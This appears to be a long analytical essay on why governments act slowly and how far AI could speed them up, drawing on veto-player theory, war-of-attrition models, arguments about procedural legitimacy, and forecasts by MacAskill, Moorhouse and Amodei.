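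Persuasion's *Vetocracy and the Undermining of American Global Power* applies the term "vetocracy" to the House of Representatives in 2023. The Republicans had a narrow majority and needed 15 rounds of voting to make Kevin McCarthy the Speaker. To win, he agreed that any single member could call for his removal. One member did that after he relied on Democratic votes to keep the government funded, and the House then had no leader and could not act. More analysis probably would not have shortened any of this, because the holdouts knew what they were voting on.

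### Veto players

These examples fit a theory that George Tsebelis developed in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) to compare political systems by their capacity to change policy. He assumed that each veto player has an ideal policy and favors any change that brings policy closer to it. Only policies that every veto player prefers to the present one can replace it, and Tsebelis called this set of policies the winset. When the winset is small, policy can't change much, and veto players who find change difficult may not bother with the small changes that remain possible.

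An invented example with a single issue shows how the set shrinks. Suppose households in a city pay $4 a month for water, and a mayor and several coalition partners must all agree to any change. The mayor's ideal charge is $10, so he would accept anything between $4 and $16.

| Who must agree | Their ideal charges | Charges they all prefer to $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor | $10 | $4 to $16 |
| Mayor and one partner | $10, $7 | $4 to $10 |
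| Mayor and two partners | $10, $7, $5 | $4 to $6 |
| Mayor and three partners | $10, $7, $5, $3 | None |

If a new water system requires a charge of $9, the mayor and the first partner can build it, but the second partner will refuse. Tsebelis proved that adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, the set of changes that every veto player would accept, though it doesn't always shrink it. A partner whose ideal charge is $12 would accept anything up to $20 and so would rule out nothing that the others allow.

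The room for agreement depends on how far apart the decision-makers' preferences are, as well as on how many of them must agree. If only the mayor and the first partner have to agree, but that partner's ideal charge is $5 instead of $7, the range they share narrows from $4–$10 to $4–$6. Tsebelis also found that divisions within a party can make change easier. When a party decides by majority and its members disagree over several issues, most of them may still support a proposal that is slightly farther from the party's central position than the present policy is.

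*Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) counts many veto players in the United States and Italy but only one in Britain and Greece. Large policy changes are therefore possible in Britain and Greece, though not certain. Tsebelis does not regard slow change as bad in itself, since people who like the present policy will want a system that protects it.

The theory covers only part of the water case. The finance minister could be a veto player, but the union, the businesses and the mafias are not, because no law requires their agreement. They influence the outcome by making politicians less willing to agree. Vetoes in the legislature also don't stop all government action. Where laws are hard to change, Tsebelis expects judges and officials to act more independently. An agency using powers it already has may be limited mainly by its staff.

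Analysis can also help in some cases. If the mayor and two partners have to agree, and every known design requires a $9 charge, the project is stuck. If an engineer finds a design that needs only $5.50, it can go ahead without anyone changing their mind. Once the third partner has to agree too, the engineer can succeed only with a design that needs no increase. More analysis can turn up proposals within the range that everyone accepts, but it doesn't by itself widen that range.

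The range can widen if doing nothing becomes worse. Suppose inflation erodes the $4 charge until it is worth $1 in the old money. All four politicians, including the one who wanted $3, now prefer any charge between $1 and $5 to the eroded one. Tsebelis noted that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", since what happens without a decision is not always what happened before. Rapid technological change might ease some deadlocks this way, by making old laws fit so badly that every side prefers a new one. But governments would then act only after the harm had built up, which is the problem faster government is supposed to prevent.

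### The war of attrition

Tsebelis's theory covers how far policy can move, but not how long a change will take. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) offers a theory of why countries keep running large budget deficits when everyone can see that the deficits will have to end and that waiting makes the cure more costly. In their model, the groups involved agree that reform is needed but not on who should pay for it. Each holds out, hoping the other will give in and accept the larger share. This is called a war of attrition, a term biologists use for contests in which two animals compete for a prize until one gives up.

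In the model there are two groups. Until they agree, the government covers part of its deficit in damaging ways, such as by printing money, and the resulting inflation hurts both groups. When one group concedes, ordinary taxes close the deficit, and the group that conceded pays more than half of them. Each group knows how much waiting costs it, but can only estimate how much it costs the other. A group should then wait another month as long as

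*h* × *G* > *c*

where *h* is the chance that the other side concedes in that month, *G* is how much better off the group is if it wins than if it loses, and *c* is what a month of waiting costs it.

Suppose that households and businesses both want a new water system and disagree only about who should pay the extra cost. Winning is worth 100 to each side, and each side loses 10 for every month without the system. The households should hold out as long as they think the chance that the businesses will concede in the next month is more than 10 percent. If they put the chance at 25 percent, waiting another month gains them 25 on average and loses them 10. Each month that the businesses don't concede, the households learn that waiting hurts the businesses less than it might have, and they lower their estimate. Once it falls below 10 percent, they are better off conceding.

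Both sides know the solution throughout. If they already believe the system is worth building, a new study proving it would change none of the three numbers. Their combined losses from waiting can also exceed what winning is worth. If each side has a 10 percent chance of giving in each month, the dispute lasts a little over five months on average, and together they lose about 105, more than the 100 that winning is worth to either.

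In Alesina and Drazen's model, reform is immediate if the burden is split evenly, because no one gains by holding out. The expected delay grows as the split becomes more uneven. The groups agree sooner when waiting costs them more. If the cost in the water example fell from 10 to 5 a month, the households would hold out until the chance of a concession fell to 5 percent. Measures that make a bad situation bearable, such as linking wages to prices during inflation, can therefore prolong it. By the same logic, AI tools that help people live with a bad policy could delay its replacement.

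Information has a role in the model, though not the one that policy analysts usually have in mind. The delay arises because neither side is sure how long the other can last. If everybody knew which group suffered more from waiting, that group would concede at once, because it could not hope to win. An AI system that both sides trusted to estimate each other's costs could thus end a deadlock without adding anything to what they know about the reform. However, each side gains from appearing tougher than it is, and would have every reason to mislead such a system. (Other models let information change people's votes directly, which this one does not.)

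The historical cases in the paper are the best evidence here that governments were not short of thinking. In the fall of 1922, the French finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 percent across the board. The Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, while the Socialists wanted a levy on wealth and a more progressive income tax, and both opposed him. For eighteen months nothing was done, while inflation rose, capital left the country and speculators bet against the franc. A conservative tax bill passed in March 1924, but that spring's election brought in a divided left-wing coalition, which debated the wealth levy without result while the finances got worse. Raymond Poincaré finally stabilized them in 1926 with a program quite similar to the one he had put forward in 1924. Israel's government had likewise rejected many parts of its successful July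 1985 program when they were proposed earlier.

In France, a workable plan seems to have existed about two years before it succeeded. Who held power changed in the meantime. The right had consolidated its position by 1926, and Poincaré's program raised taxes on the lower middle class while cutting rates for the richest. Britain also came out of the First World War with a large deficit, but it closed the gap quickly because the dominant Conservatives could choose who bore the burden. In Germany, a law that let the government act by decree broke the deadlock in 1923.

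Alesina and Drazen chose these episodes to motivate their model and acknowledged that no single model explains every delay. Two programs that look alike to economists decades later may also have differed in ways that mattered at the time. Still, Alesina and Drazen argued that a war of attrition can delay any efficient reform that strongly affects who gains and who loses, including the opening of trade and financial markets.

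### Whether the plan is also thinking

Fukuyama's water example is open to an objection from his own essay, where he wrote that what is missing is "an implementation plan to put it in place in city X". Writing such a plan is cognitive labor, so the example seems to show a shortage of something AI could supply.

Fukuyama had himself treated political strategy as a kind of analysis. In a 2018 essay in The American Interest on how universities teach public policy, he discussed what it would take to introduce a carbon tax. Someone would have to build a coalition, neutralize the die-hard opponents and persuade the undecided. He counted this work, including the message and the handling of state and federal politics, as part of an implementation strategy. He wanted students to spend more time on such matters and less on the policy itself. If good strategists are rare, an AI system that could do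 their job would shorten some delays.

A plan for the water system might phase in the higher charges, guarantee current workers their jobs until they retire, and have contractors dig up one street at a time. Somebody has to fit the plan to a particular city's pay scales, leaking pipes and loan terms, and a small water authority may not have anyone who can. To that extent the objection is right, and Fukuyama drew the line between knowledge and politics too sharply. But every concession costs money, since job guarantees use up some of the savings from automation and phased charges mean that the finance minister has to borrow more. The plan shifts the burden without removing it, so each group may still hope to leave it to another. The plan also needs police who are willing to enforce it against armed mafias.

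In the 2018 essay, Fukuyama added that an analysis of the strategy may well show that the goal is unachievable without some external shock. Reformers might then narrow the policy or pursue a different goal. Finding this out early could save them years of hopeless campaigning, but the residents of city X would still be without their water system.

If AI finishes the plan in a day, the groups can start waiting each other out a year earlier, which saves a year. But their contest gets shorter only if the plan changes what each side gains by holding out, for example by splitting the cost more evenly. In the invented rule from earlier, that contest would be part of the 16 months of waiting for agreement.

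A second objection is that Fukuyama's essay is about economic growth, not the speed of government. Two of his three levels have little to do with how fast officials decide. A city council could approve a water system in an afternoon and then wait years for pipes. His political examples show why some things never happen, but they don't show how long a decision takes when one is made. The case for applying his view to government speed rests more on his writing about vetocracy.

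In the interview with Walker, he said that social institutions have always adapted to new technology after a lag, and that he expects a longer lag this time because the technology will move much faster. Both points would be equally true if institutions were slow because they had too few analysts, so they don't help us decide whether analysis or agreement is scarcer.

Elsewhere in the same interview, Fukuyama gave a different reason why agencies work badly. He thinks American officials have too little freedom to use their own judgment, because politicians control them through thousands of pages of detailed rules, even for buying a desk or a computer. Following these rules takes labor, and AI could do much of it. Fukuyama would rather give officials more authority, which would remove the work altogether, but the politicians who wrote the rules would have to agree to give up some control.

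## The case that some delay is what makes government legitimate

Fukuyama and Ball treat the wait for agreement as an obstacle. Other writers, including the political theorist Jonathan White, think governments should keep part of the delay even if AI could remove it. *In praise of sluggish politics* (Eagleton, 2024) summarizes White's view as a contrast between the quick fixes that technocrats and strongmen offer and the open-ended deliberation through which a people governs itself.

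The case for keeping some delay has three premises:

1. People who lose a political decision accept it more readily if they had a fair say beforehand.
2. A fair say takes calendar time, because people have to hear about a proposal, think about it and organize with others.
3. Officials can't do the hearing, thinking and organizing on the public's behalf, and neither can the officials' AI systems.

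If all three are true, a legitimate decision takes a minimum amount of time that extra thinking inside government can't shorten. A government could still act faster than this, but the losers would be more likely to evade the decision, fight it in court or vote for a party that promises to reverse it.

This argument defends only some delays. The invented rule from earlier spends 18 of its 48 months in queues, and nobody outside the agency gets a say while a draft waits for an economist to review it. Someone who accepts all three premises can still want AI to clear those queues. The dispute is over the 8 months of mandated waiting and whatever part of the 16 months spent waiting for agreement lets opponents make their case.

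### Waits that the law requires

Lawmakers have written some of these delays into statutes, treaties and constitutions.

| Wait | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public comments on a proposed US federal rule | No minimum in the statute; a 1993 executive order recommends at least 60 days in most cases | People can object before the agency decides |
| Time between publication of a US rule and the date it takes effect | At least 30 days, or 60 for a major rule | People can prepare to comply, and Congress can try to overturn a major rule first |
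| Scrutiny of draft EU laws by national parliaments | Eight weeks | Parliaments can object that their own countries should handle the matter |
| US federal elections | Every two years for the House, every four for the president | Voters can remove their leaders on a date the leaders can't move |

The comment requirement and the 30-day period come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how US agencies make rules. The 60-day period comes from the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Both laws let an agency skip the wait if it has good cause, and the EU allows exceptions in urgent cases.

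A major US rule that goes through both 60-day periods takes at least four months, because the comment period comes before the final rule and the second period comes after it. If a tenfold speed-up gave the invented rule only 4.8 months in total, less than a month would be left for all analysis, drafting and agreement.

Whether AI could safely shorten a delay depends on what people do during it. A trade association that used to need six weeks to read a long proposal and draft a response might need a day, so a comment period that exists for reading could be much shorter. But understanding a rule sooner won't make a factory ready much sooner if it has to buy equipment or retrain workers before the rule takes effect. A national parliament can use AI to analyze an EU draft overnight, but its members still have to meet and vote. Fixed elections limit how long a government can act before it has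 to answer to voters, which has little to do with reading time. Shulman's suggestion of more frequent elections would make governments answer to voters sooner without removing that check.

### Haste, debate and the executive

An early defense of slow legislatures appears in *The Federalist*, a series of essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. In Federalist 70, Hamilton argued for a single president because one person can act quickly and decisively, but he thought speed in a legislature did harm more often than good. He conceded that disputes between parties sometimes block useful plans, but argued that they also encourage deliberation and restrain the majority. Federalist 63, usually attributed to Madison, adds that a senate can hold back a measure that the public demands in a moment of passion and would later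 regret.

These are mainly arguments that slower decisions are better, and they don't show that the losers accept such decisions more readily. Madison's point also doesn't depend on a shortage of information. An AI adviser could tell an angry public on the first day that it will regret what it is asking for, but people may have to calm down before they believe it.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron came closer to the question of acceptance. In *Parliamentary Recklessness* (2008), he asked how a country can make laws fairly when its people disagree about what the laws should be. He argued that robust debate and a careful process are needed both to make better laws and to keep the public's trust in democracy. His example was New Zealand, which has no second chamber and whose government often uses "urgency", a procedure for passing bills faster. In Scoop's *International Expert Warns New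 Zealand's Law-Making Process Is In Grave Danger* (2008), he complained that New Zealanders defended the loss of each safeguard by pointing to another country that lacked it, without considering how many they had lost altogether. He feared that members of Parliament now only stated positions they had settled in advance, and that the wider society might come to do the same.

Debate takes time, but a slower process doesn't always produce more of it. Waldron favors a second chamber partly because it gives a bill another place to be debated. Double Aspect's *Dreaming Double* (2012) doubts that a second chamber would increase debate unless both chambers were committed to debating bills fully. Geiringer, Higbee and McLeay point out in *What's the Hurry?* that New Zealand governments sometimes use urgency to skip the mandated pauses between a bill's stages, but that this doesn't necessarily reduce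 the scrutiny the bill gets. Even then, they write, the public can be left feeling that Parliament isn't following its own rules. So a government that uses AI to examine a bill thoroughly in a week might make a good law and still lose trust, because the public can't easily tell that the examination was thorough.

Waldron objects to the absence of debate, so a parliament that held a real debate in a week might satisfy him. His argument therefore doesn't establish how much calendar time people need to have a fair say. *Law at the right time*, which argues for slower lawmaking, comes closer to doing so. It observes that people are not always ready for what a law requires of them, and that ambitious anti-discrimination and environmental laws often meet resistance. But getting ready could take years, far longer than any comment period, and passing the law may itself help people get ready.

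The political theorist William Scheuerman has looked most directly at what happens to democracy when the rest of society speeds up. According to his *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*, democratic theorists have long assumed that the executive can act fast, but that deliberation among more than a few people has to be unhurried because many views and interests must be expressed and acknowledged. If both are true and society demands ever quicker responses, power will tend to move from legislatures to the executive. Presidents and prime ministers can encourage the shift by exploiting or even manufacturing crises. Scheuerman cautioned that only systematic research could show whether acceleration really has this effect. His later chapter *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024) extended the concern to the whole division of power between branches of government, which he compared to finely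 tuned clockwork.

AI could make this worse if agencies that report to the president adopt it quickly while the legislature's calendar stays the same. On Scheuerman's account, a faster government would then also be one in which the executive has more power. Comparing only how long governments take to act would miss this drawback.

But Scheuerman ended by doubting the assumption he started from, that executives are fast and popular deliberation is slow. The modern executive is a collection of competing offices, and even dictatorships can be slow and inefficient. The idea that popular deliberation is slow dates from a time when representatives traveled for days to meet and news took weeks to arrive. Huge numbers of people can now exchange views almost instantly, though he left open whether those exchanges can be reasoned and well considered.

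His doubt weakens the second premise but doesn't refute it. Hearing about a proposal no longer takes weeks, and people can find others who share their objections faster than before. AI could also explain a draft law to each person in terms of their own job or town. It's less clear that technology shortens the time people need to think a proposal over, talk to people they trust and perhaps change their minds. If that is the slow part, the minimum delay is shorter than the framers of the Constitution assumed but still well above zero.

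### Whether procedures create legitimacy

Even if people need a fair say, the procedures that now cause the delay may not give them one. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, makes this argument about US agencies. He disputes a common belief among American lawyers that agencies need strict procedures to be legitimate and to avoid capture by special interests. He thinks legitimacy comes mostly from the perception that an agency is "capable, informed, prompt, responsive, and fair". Procedures sometimes help with this, but they can also divert staff into paperwork and keep an agency from doing its job, so their overall effect on legitimacy is unclear.

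His best-known evidence is a list of powerful institutions that follow few of these procedures but still have the public's trust. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets its main interest rate without asking for public comments. Its decisions affect livelihoods across the country, yet in a 2018 Pew survey 63 percent of Americans viewed it favorably and 19 percent unfavorably. The law exempts military functions from the usual rulemaking procedures, and public confidence in the military has stayed high. The tax authority long ignored many procedural rules, and Americans kept paying their taxes, even when they were unlikely to be caught evading them.

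The central bank is a counterexample to a strong version of the first premise. When it raises rates, most of the borrowers who lose accept the decision, though they had no say in it. But the list doesn't show that an agency could drop its procedures without harm. People may trust the military for reasons unrelated to rulemaking, and they might trust some of the other bodies more if those bodies consulted more. Bagley also concedes that popularity isn't the same as legitimacy. The premise is about how the losers feel about a particular decision, and the figures only measure how people feel about an institution.

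His case study of water regulation is closer to that. After the Supreme Court twice ruled that federal agencies had read their powers under the Clean Water Act too broadly, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Army Corps of Engineers tried to define which waters the act covers. They answered more than a million comments and compiled a report on 1,200 scientific studies. They had proposed a loose standard for deciding which wetlands were close enough to count, and most comments on that standard called it too vague or too expansive. The most common request was for a definite rule, so in 2015 the agencies adopted one based on distance. A number of states, many of which had asked for distance limits, promptly sued, arguing among other things that the final rule had strayed too far from the proposal. A court blocked the rule nationwide, other courts later issued conflicting orders,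 and by 2019 about half the states were under the new rule and half under older ones.

In the water case, the losers had an unusually full say and still did not accept the result. They objected to the substance and used the procedure to fight it. Bagley concludes from such fights that half a century of strict procedures has failed to win over opponents of federal agencies, because those opponents distrust state power itself. He has no comparison country or period, and the opposition might have been fiercer with less consultation. But the water case makes it hard to assume that consultation leads to acceptance.

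The people who use comment periods are also not a fair sample of those affected. Bagley cites a study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee of 40 rules at four agencies, in which business interests submitted nine times as many comments as public interest groups. The agencies appeared to change their rules to suit business but not others. In another study he cites, of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, industry sent 81 percent of the comments and public interest groups 4 percent. Before the rules were proposed, industry also had 170 times as many contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. Firms can afford to write long technical comments, and an agency that fears a lawsuit pays attention to whoever seems likely to sue.

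A defender of slow government could reply that these figures are a reason to improve the comment period rather than shorten it. Bagley mentions two such proposals from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who would subsidize groups that speak for the public and limit how much material anyone can submit. Neither requires more time. Bagley doesn't want agencies to stop listening, and he points out that they can also do it through meetings, advertising campaigns that invite views, or negotiations with the people affected. He adds that Congress and the president can still restrain them.

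He also allows that formal procedures may increase legitimacy when a decision concerns personal rights. Corporations, he thinks, mostly weigh the costs of obeying against the costs of not obeying, so extra procedure does little to win their acceptance. By this reasoning, the case for delay is stronger when a person is about to lose a benefit than when a company faces an emissions limit.

Bagley and Waldron disagree most sharply about how to reform. Bagley wants to judge each procedure by its actual effects at a particular agency. Waldron warns that this is how a country ends up with no safeguards, since it can always find a good reason to remove the next one. Keeping procedures that do little good and losing safeguards that matter are both real dangers, and AI might make them harder to balance. If it speeds up every other step, each remaining wait will look more wasteful, and the case for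 removing the waits one at a time will get stronger.

Bagley's argument has gained influence since 2019. An essay published by the Niskanen Center describes how "abundance liberals", including Ezra Klein, have embraced it. Klein's complaint about vetocracy was about Congress, while Bagley's is about agencies that already have the authority to act.

### What it costs to act late

Delay can also destroy trust. Bagley includes promptness in his list of what makes an agency legitimate. *Two Slowness-es of Democracy*, a 2017 essay in The Brooklyn Rail, quotes Barack Obama as saying at the end of his presidency that the less effectively Congress works, the more likely people are to start giving up on the country's core values and basic institutions. The essay distinguishes slowness that is part of democracy's design, because public deliberation takes time, from slowness caused by institutions failing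 to deliberate.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether a delay gives people a fair say. When an application waits a year because two reviewers have left, the delay gives nobody a say. When Congress debates a bill for a year, members may spend some of that time deliberating and some of it trying to outlast opponents whose arguments they already know. A rough test is whether anyone affected is still learning about the proposal, forming a view or trying to persuade someone. If nobody is, the delay no longer contributes to a fair say, though it may still protect somebody's veto.

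Even well-designed delays do more harm when technology moves faster. If change comes ten times as quickly, a 60-day comment period covers as much change as 600 days do now. A government could carefully consult people about an AI system that its developer has already replaced, so their fair say would be of little use. The public may also become less patient. Engelsberg Ideas' *Can democracy cope with an age of impatience?* describes a culture of acceleration and instant gratification in which democratic systems struggle to meet the demand for speed.

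The trust a government loses by rushing is hard to weigh against the trust it loses by being late. In the research proposal *SLOMODEMO*, van Kersbergen argues that studies of democracy and time have concentrated on how citizens' views enter politics and how institutions handle them, and have paid too little attention to what governments then deliver. If so, researchers have studied the benefits of giving citizens a fair say more closely than the harm done by late results.

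### AI delegates

Hall's automated delegates, which would follow public meetings and file comments for each citizen, cast doubt on the third premise. The public's own AI might give people the say that officials' AI can't. If every household had a delegate that read each proposal as it appeared, the government could consult everyone in an afternoon, and could do so continuously instead of in occasional 60-day windows.

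This might fix much of what Bagley criticizes. He describes how people once hoped that letting anyone comment by email would balance participation in rulemaking. It didn't, because a person still had to monitor the agency, read long notices full of jargon and write something useful, all for a slight chance of changing the outcome. All of that is cognitive labor, which AI could reduce. AI would do less about industry's other advantages, such as data on its own costs and money for lawsuits. Agencies would also have to cope with far more comments.

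It is less certain that the losers would accept the result. Suppose a town decides to close a school after thousands of delegates spend an afternoon exchanging arguments. A parent who opposed the closure learns that evening that her delegate argued well and lost. She never heard the other side and had no chance to persuade a neighbor. She might accept this, as people accept losing a case argued by their lawyer, but people usually choose to use a lawyer and can follow the case. A delegate also has to rely on what it already knows about her views. If deliberation is partly meant to change people's minds, a delegate may report her opinion perfectly and still leave out what she would have thought after a month of talking about it.

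AI could also weaken the public's power over government. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks, could make the state powerful enough to control its citizens, or cause it to lose its legitimacy to private groups with powerful AI. They expect part of the change to come through the ways citizens send feedback to government, and recommend designs that combine meaningful human oversight with new forms of citizen participation. By that standard, a system of delegates should add to what people do themselves, though it would save less time the more it depended on their participation.

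### Acting faster with the checks in place

Others think governments can become much faster without dropping their checks. Enow makes this case in *The 30-Day problem*, a short essay for Oxford University's school of government, where she was a master's student. She begins with a Pentagon directive from January 2026 that requires the military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Some strategists worry that authoritarian states can simply order such deployments while democracies work through privacy law, procurement rules and legislative oversight. Enow calls the choice between speed and democracy a false one. She argues that open scrutiny catches errors that authoritarian governments miss, and that democracies can redesign their oversight to take less time.

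She suggests three main changes. Regulators could set standards for how a system must perform and let developers decide how to meet them. Legislatures could authorize standing expert bodies to make quick technical decisions within limits that elected representatives set, subject to audit and review. Laws could update automatically as technology changes, drawing on temporary rules that regulators have tested in controlled trials. She sees the beginnings of this in the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk categories in advance so that officials don't have to approve every use separately.

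The essay doesn't measure how much time any of these arrangements saves, and its Pentagon example is about a military buying software, a decision with few obvious losers. Her general idea is still sound, and it resembles Friedman's proposal to set tax and benefit rules before a recession. The public debates the limits once, for as long as it needs to, and officials then act quickly within them. The Federal Reserve already works roughly this way.

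Letting an expert body make decisions within a framework set by the legislature saves time without losing legitimacy only if people accept those decisions because they had a say in the framework. They seem to do so for interest rates, where the goal changes little from year to year. Acceptance would be harder to win for technology that raises questions nobody foresaw when the legislature set the limits. If an expert body opens an occupation to AI in 2030, a worker in that occupation may have had her say in 2027, in a debate about general principles, when neither she nor her representative knew that it would affect her job.

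## The case that AI speeds up some parts of government and leaves others slow

Some writers doubt that a single shortage explains why governments are slow. They expect AI to speed up tasks that are mostly thinking and to leave others close to their present pace. An agency might, for example, clear its backlog in a month and still wait years for a treaty. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought have each defended part of this view, but give different reasons why some parts of government would stay slow.

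### A missile crisis in 31 hours

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Second World War is over within seven months, and thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days, is over in 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and the Soviet submarine officer Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

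If everything sped up equally, history would follow the same course, because Kennedy would also think ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology will speed up and people won't. In a second version of the experiment, technology changes as much as it really did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each new development and more pressure to act on it, so they would be more likely to blunder. Conversation and learning are hard to speed up, and many institutions keep rigid schedules.

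The missile crisis example overstates the problem a little. The crisis could have ended in 31 hours only if the Soviet ships had crossed the Atlantic ten times as fast, and the speed of weapons and machines will also limit how short a future crisis can be. The second version leaves out the help people would have. An official who is awake for 100 minutes a day but has AI staff working around the clock would wake up to an excellent briefing. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help significantly, but they don't expect this to be enough. The briefing would save the official reading time, but she would have no more hours than before to persuade her colleagues.

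They also have to explain why slow laboratories would not hold back technology in the same way. They concede that drug trials and other experiments take time, but argue that overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine stood still, they say, mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance so far that the decade still saw a century's worth of progress. That reasoning doesn't apply to a single rule or law, which has to pass through every stage, so drafting it faster can't make up for a slow vote. Amdahl made a similar argument about computers. The averaging argument could apply to government as a whole, though. If agencies handled millions of routine applications in days, the average speed of decisions would rise even if constitutional amendments took as long as ever. But that average would hide the few decisions that matter most when technology is changing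 quickly.

### What can wait for better AI

If AI will soon be much better at solving problems, governments might do best to leave most of them until then. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI is about to transform the search. They think nanotechnology will probably come late enough that most preparation for it can wait, although a few people should learn the subject now. They would also put off some decisions. Countries could agree not to send probes beyond the solar system for now, to give people time to work out, with AI's help, how to govern space settlement.

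They would start on other tasks now because those tasks take calendar time:

- New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and they doubt that even superintelligent AI would necessarily shorten this by much.
- People need time to learn. If humans still make the important decisions, those decisions will depend on what they already know and believe when change speeds up.
- Political terms usually last years, and finding a new chief executive can take months or years. Whoever is in office when the acceleration begins may stay there for much of it.

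Terms of office are the clearest of these cases, because more analysis does not bring the next election closer. If a century of change happened in a decade, a four-year presidential term would cover as much change as forty years do now.

The claim about treaties is harder to assess because MacAskill and Moorhouse don't say what delays negotiations. A treaty might take five years because a small foreign ministry has only two experts on the subject, which is a shortage of cognitive labor that AI should ease, or because two governments want different things and haven't agreed. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI diplomats to broker deals that rivals could not otherwise reach, which would be a reason to expect faster treaties. Their advice to start early is still sensible if nobody knows which kind of delay will be more common, since starting early has little downside.

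Early agreement can also help governments recognize a problem sooner. If AI improves by modest steps, there may never be a day when everyone agrees that something serious is happening. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest settling on a trigger in advance, such as the point at which AI has automated half of machine learning researchers' work. As with Friedman's tax rules, people would argue over the rule before the emergency, though they could still disagree about whether AI had reached the 50 percent mark.

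A government that can't speed up could try to slow the technology down. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to proceed more cautiously, and that mandatory tests before release would slow the fastest phase. They also suggest starting the acceleration sooner, so that it stretches over more years and has a lower peak. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, partly because governments would otherwise have too little time to work out policy.

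Slowing AI development would make every kind of government delay less harmful, including the kinds that more thinking can't shorten. But the plan Axios described calls for a deal among the major powers, with a verified slowdown by the United States and China, and treaties between rivals may be among the slowest things governments do.

### Returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the 2024 essay that Ball was answering, Amodei considers how much intelligence can speed things up. He assumes AI systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects both the idea that such systems would transform the world in days and the idea that they would add very little.

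Economists ask how much output an extra unit of labor, land or capital would add. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same about intelligence, namely how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. He calls the answer the marginal returns to intelligence. Where the returns are low, something other than thinking is the main limit. He guesses at five factors that could be that limit, and the last column of the table applies them to government.

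| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | A comparable problem in government |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time | Workers need months to lay pipes after a council approves them |
| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without more accelerator data | A ministry waits for the results of a pilot program |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Officials argue over an economic forecast that nobody can make well |
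| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials, and people resist changing their habits | A coalition partner refuses to agree |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Seldom relevant to a decision |

Constraints from humans matter most here, since they cover both mandated waiting and waiting for agreement. Amodei writes that many things can't be done without breaking laws, harming people or "messing up society", and that an AI with the right values would not want to do these things. He names nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that work well but have had much less impact than they could have, because of regulation or misplaced fears. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, he also thinks that anything involving communication with people can only go so fast.

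He expects these factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, then less over time as intelligence increasingly "routes around" them, although they never disappear completely. For biology, he predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very skeptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and some will fail.

Amodei doesn't extend that forecast to government. He is less confident about economic growth than about inventing technologies, because people constrain the economy in many ways. He is also much less confident about his ideas for better government, such as AI that helps judges or finds common ground among citizens, and says they may be "unrealistically utopian". In a footnote he guesses that the pace he describes is close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. By 2026 he was describing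 politics as the slow part. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

Readers have criticized the 2024 essay as both too optimistic and too cautious about the pace of progress. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen expects slower progress than Amodei does because he sees human imperfections and current legal and institutional constraints as more binding. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Machines of Loving Grace* objected that nobody can be confident that most of the bottlenecks are unavoidable, since AI would apply many times more intellectual labor than civilization has spent on any topic so far. Neither critic estimates how much time is at stake. The LessWrong objection is stronger for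 physical obstacles than for legal ones, because an engineer who finds a cheaper way to run an experiment can simply use it, while a lawyer who finds a cheaper way to satisfy a statute still needs a regulator or court to accept it.

### Routing around a law

Amodei counts only ethical ways of getting around legal constraints, which rules out cheating. He gives three examples for clinical trials. AI could improve the science so that human trials become cheaper or less necessary. It could also help improve the trial system and help create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy.

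Better science is the easiest of these to defend. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. A drug with a large effect gets approved much faster under the existing rules, and the regulator can still reject it. Similarly, he expects cheaper clean technology to make many objections to climate policy moot, just as an engineer who finds a $5.50 design for the water system removes a partner's reason to block a $9 one. Such advances can speed up government without anyone giving up a veto, but someone has to invent the better drug or the cheaper pipe first.

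Improving the trial system is still subject to the political constraint, because a legislature or an agency has to adopt the new rules, and people who prefer the old ones can object. AI can supply the draft and the evidence, but the reform then takes as long as others of its kind. Ball's complaint about good proposals that are never adopted applies here.

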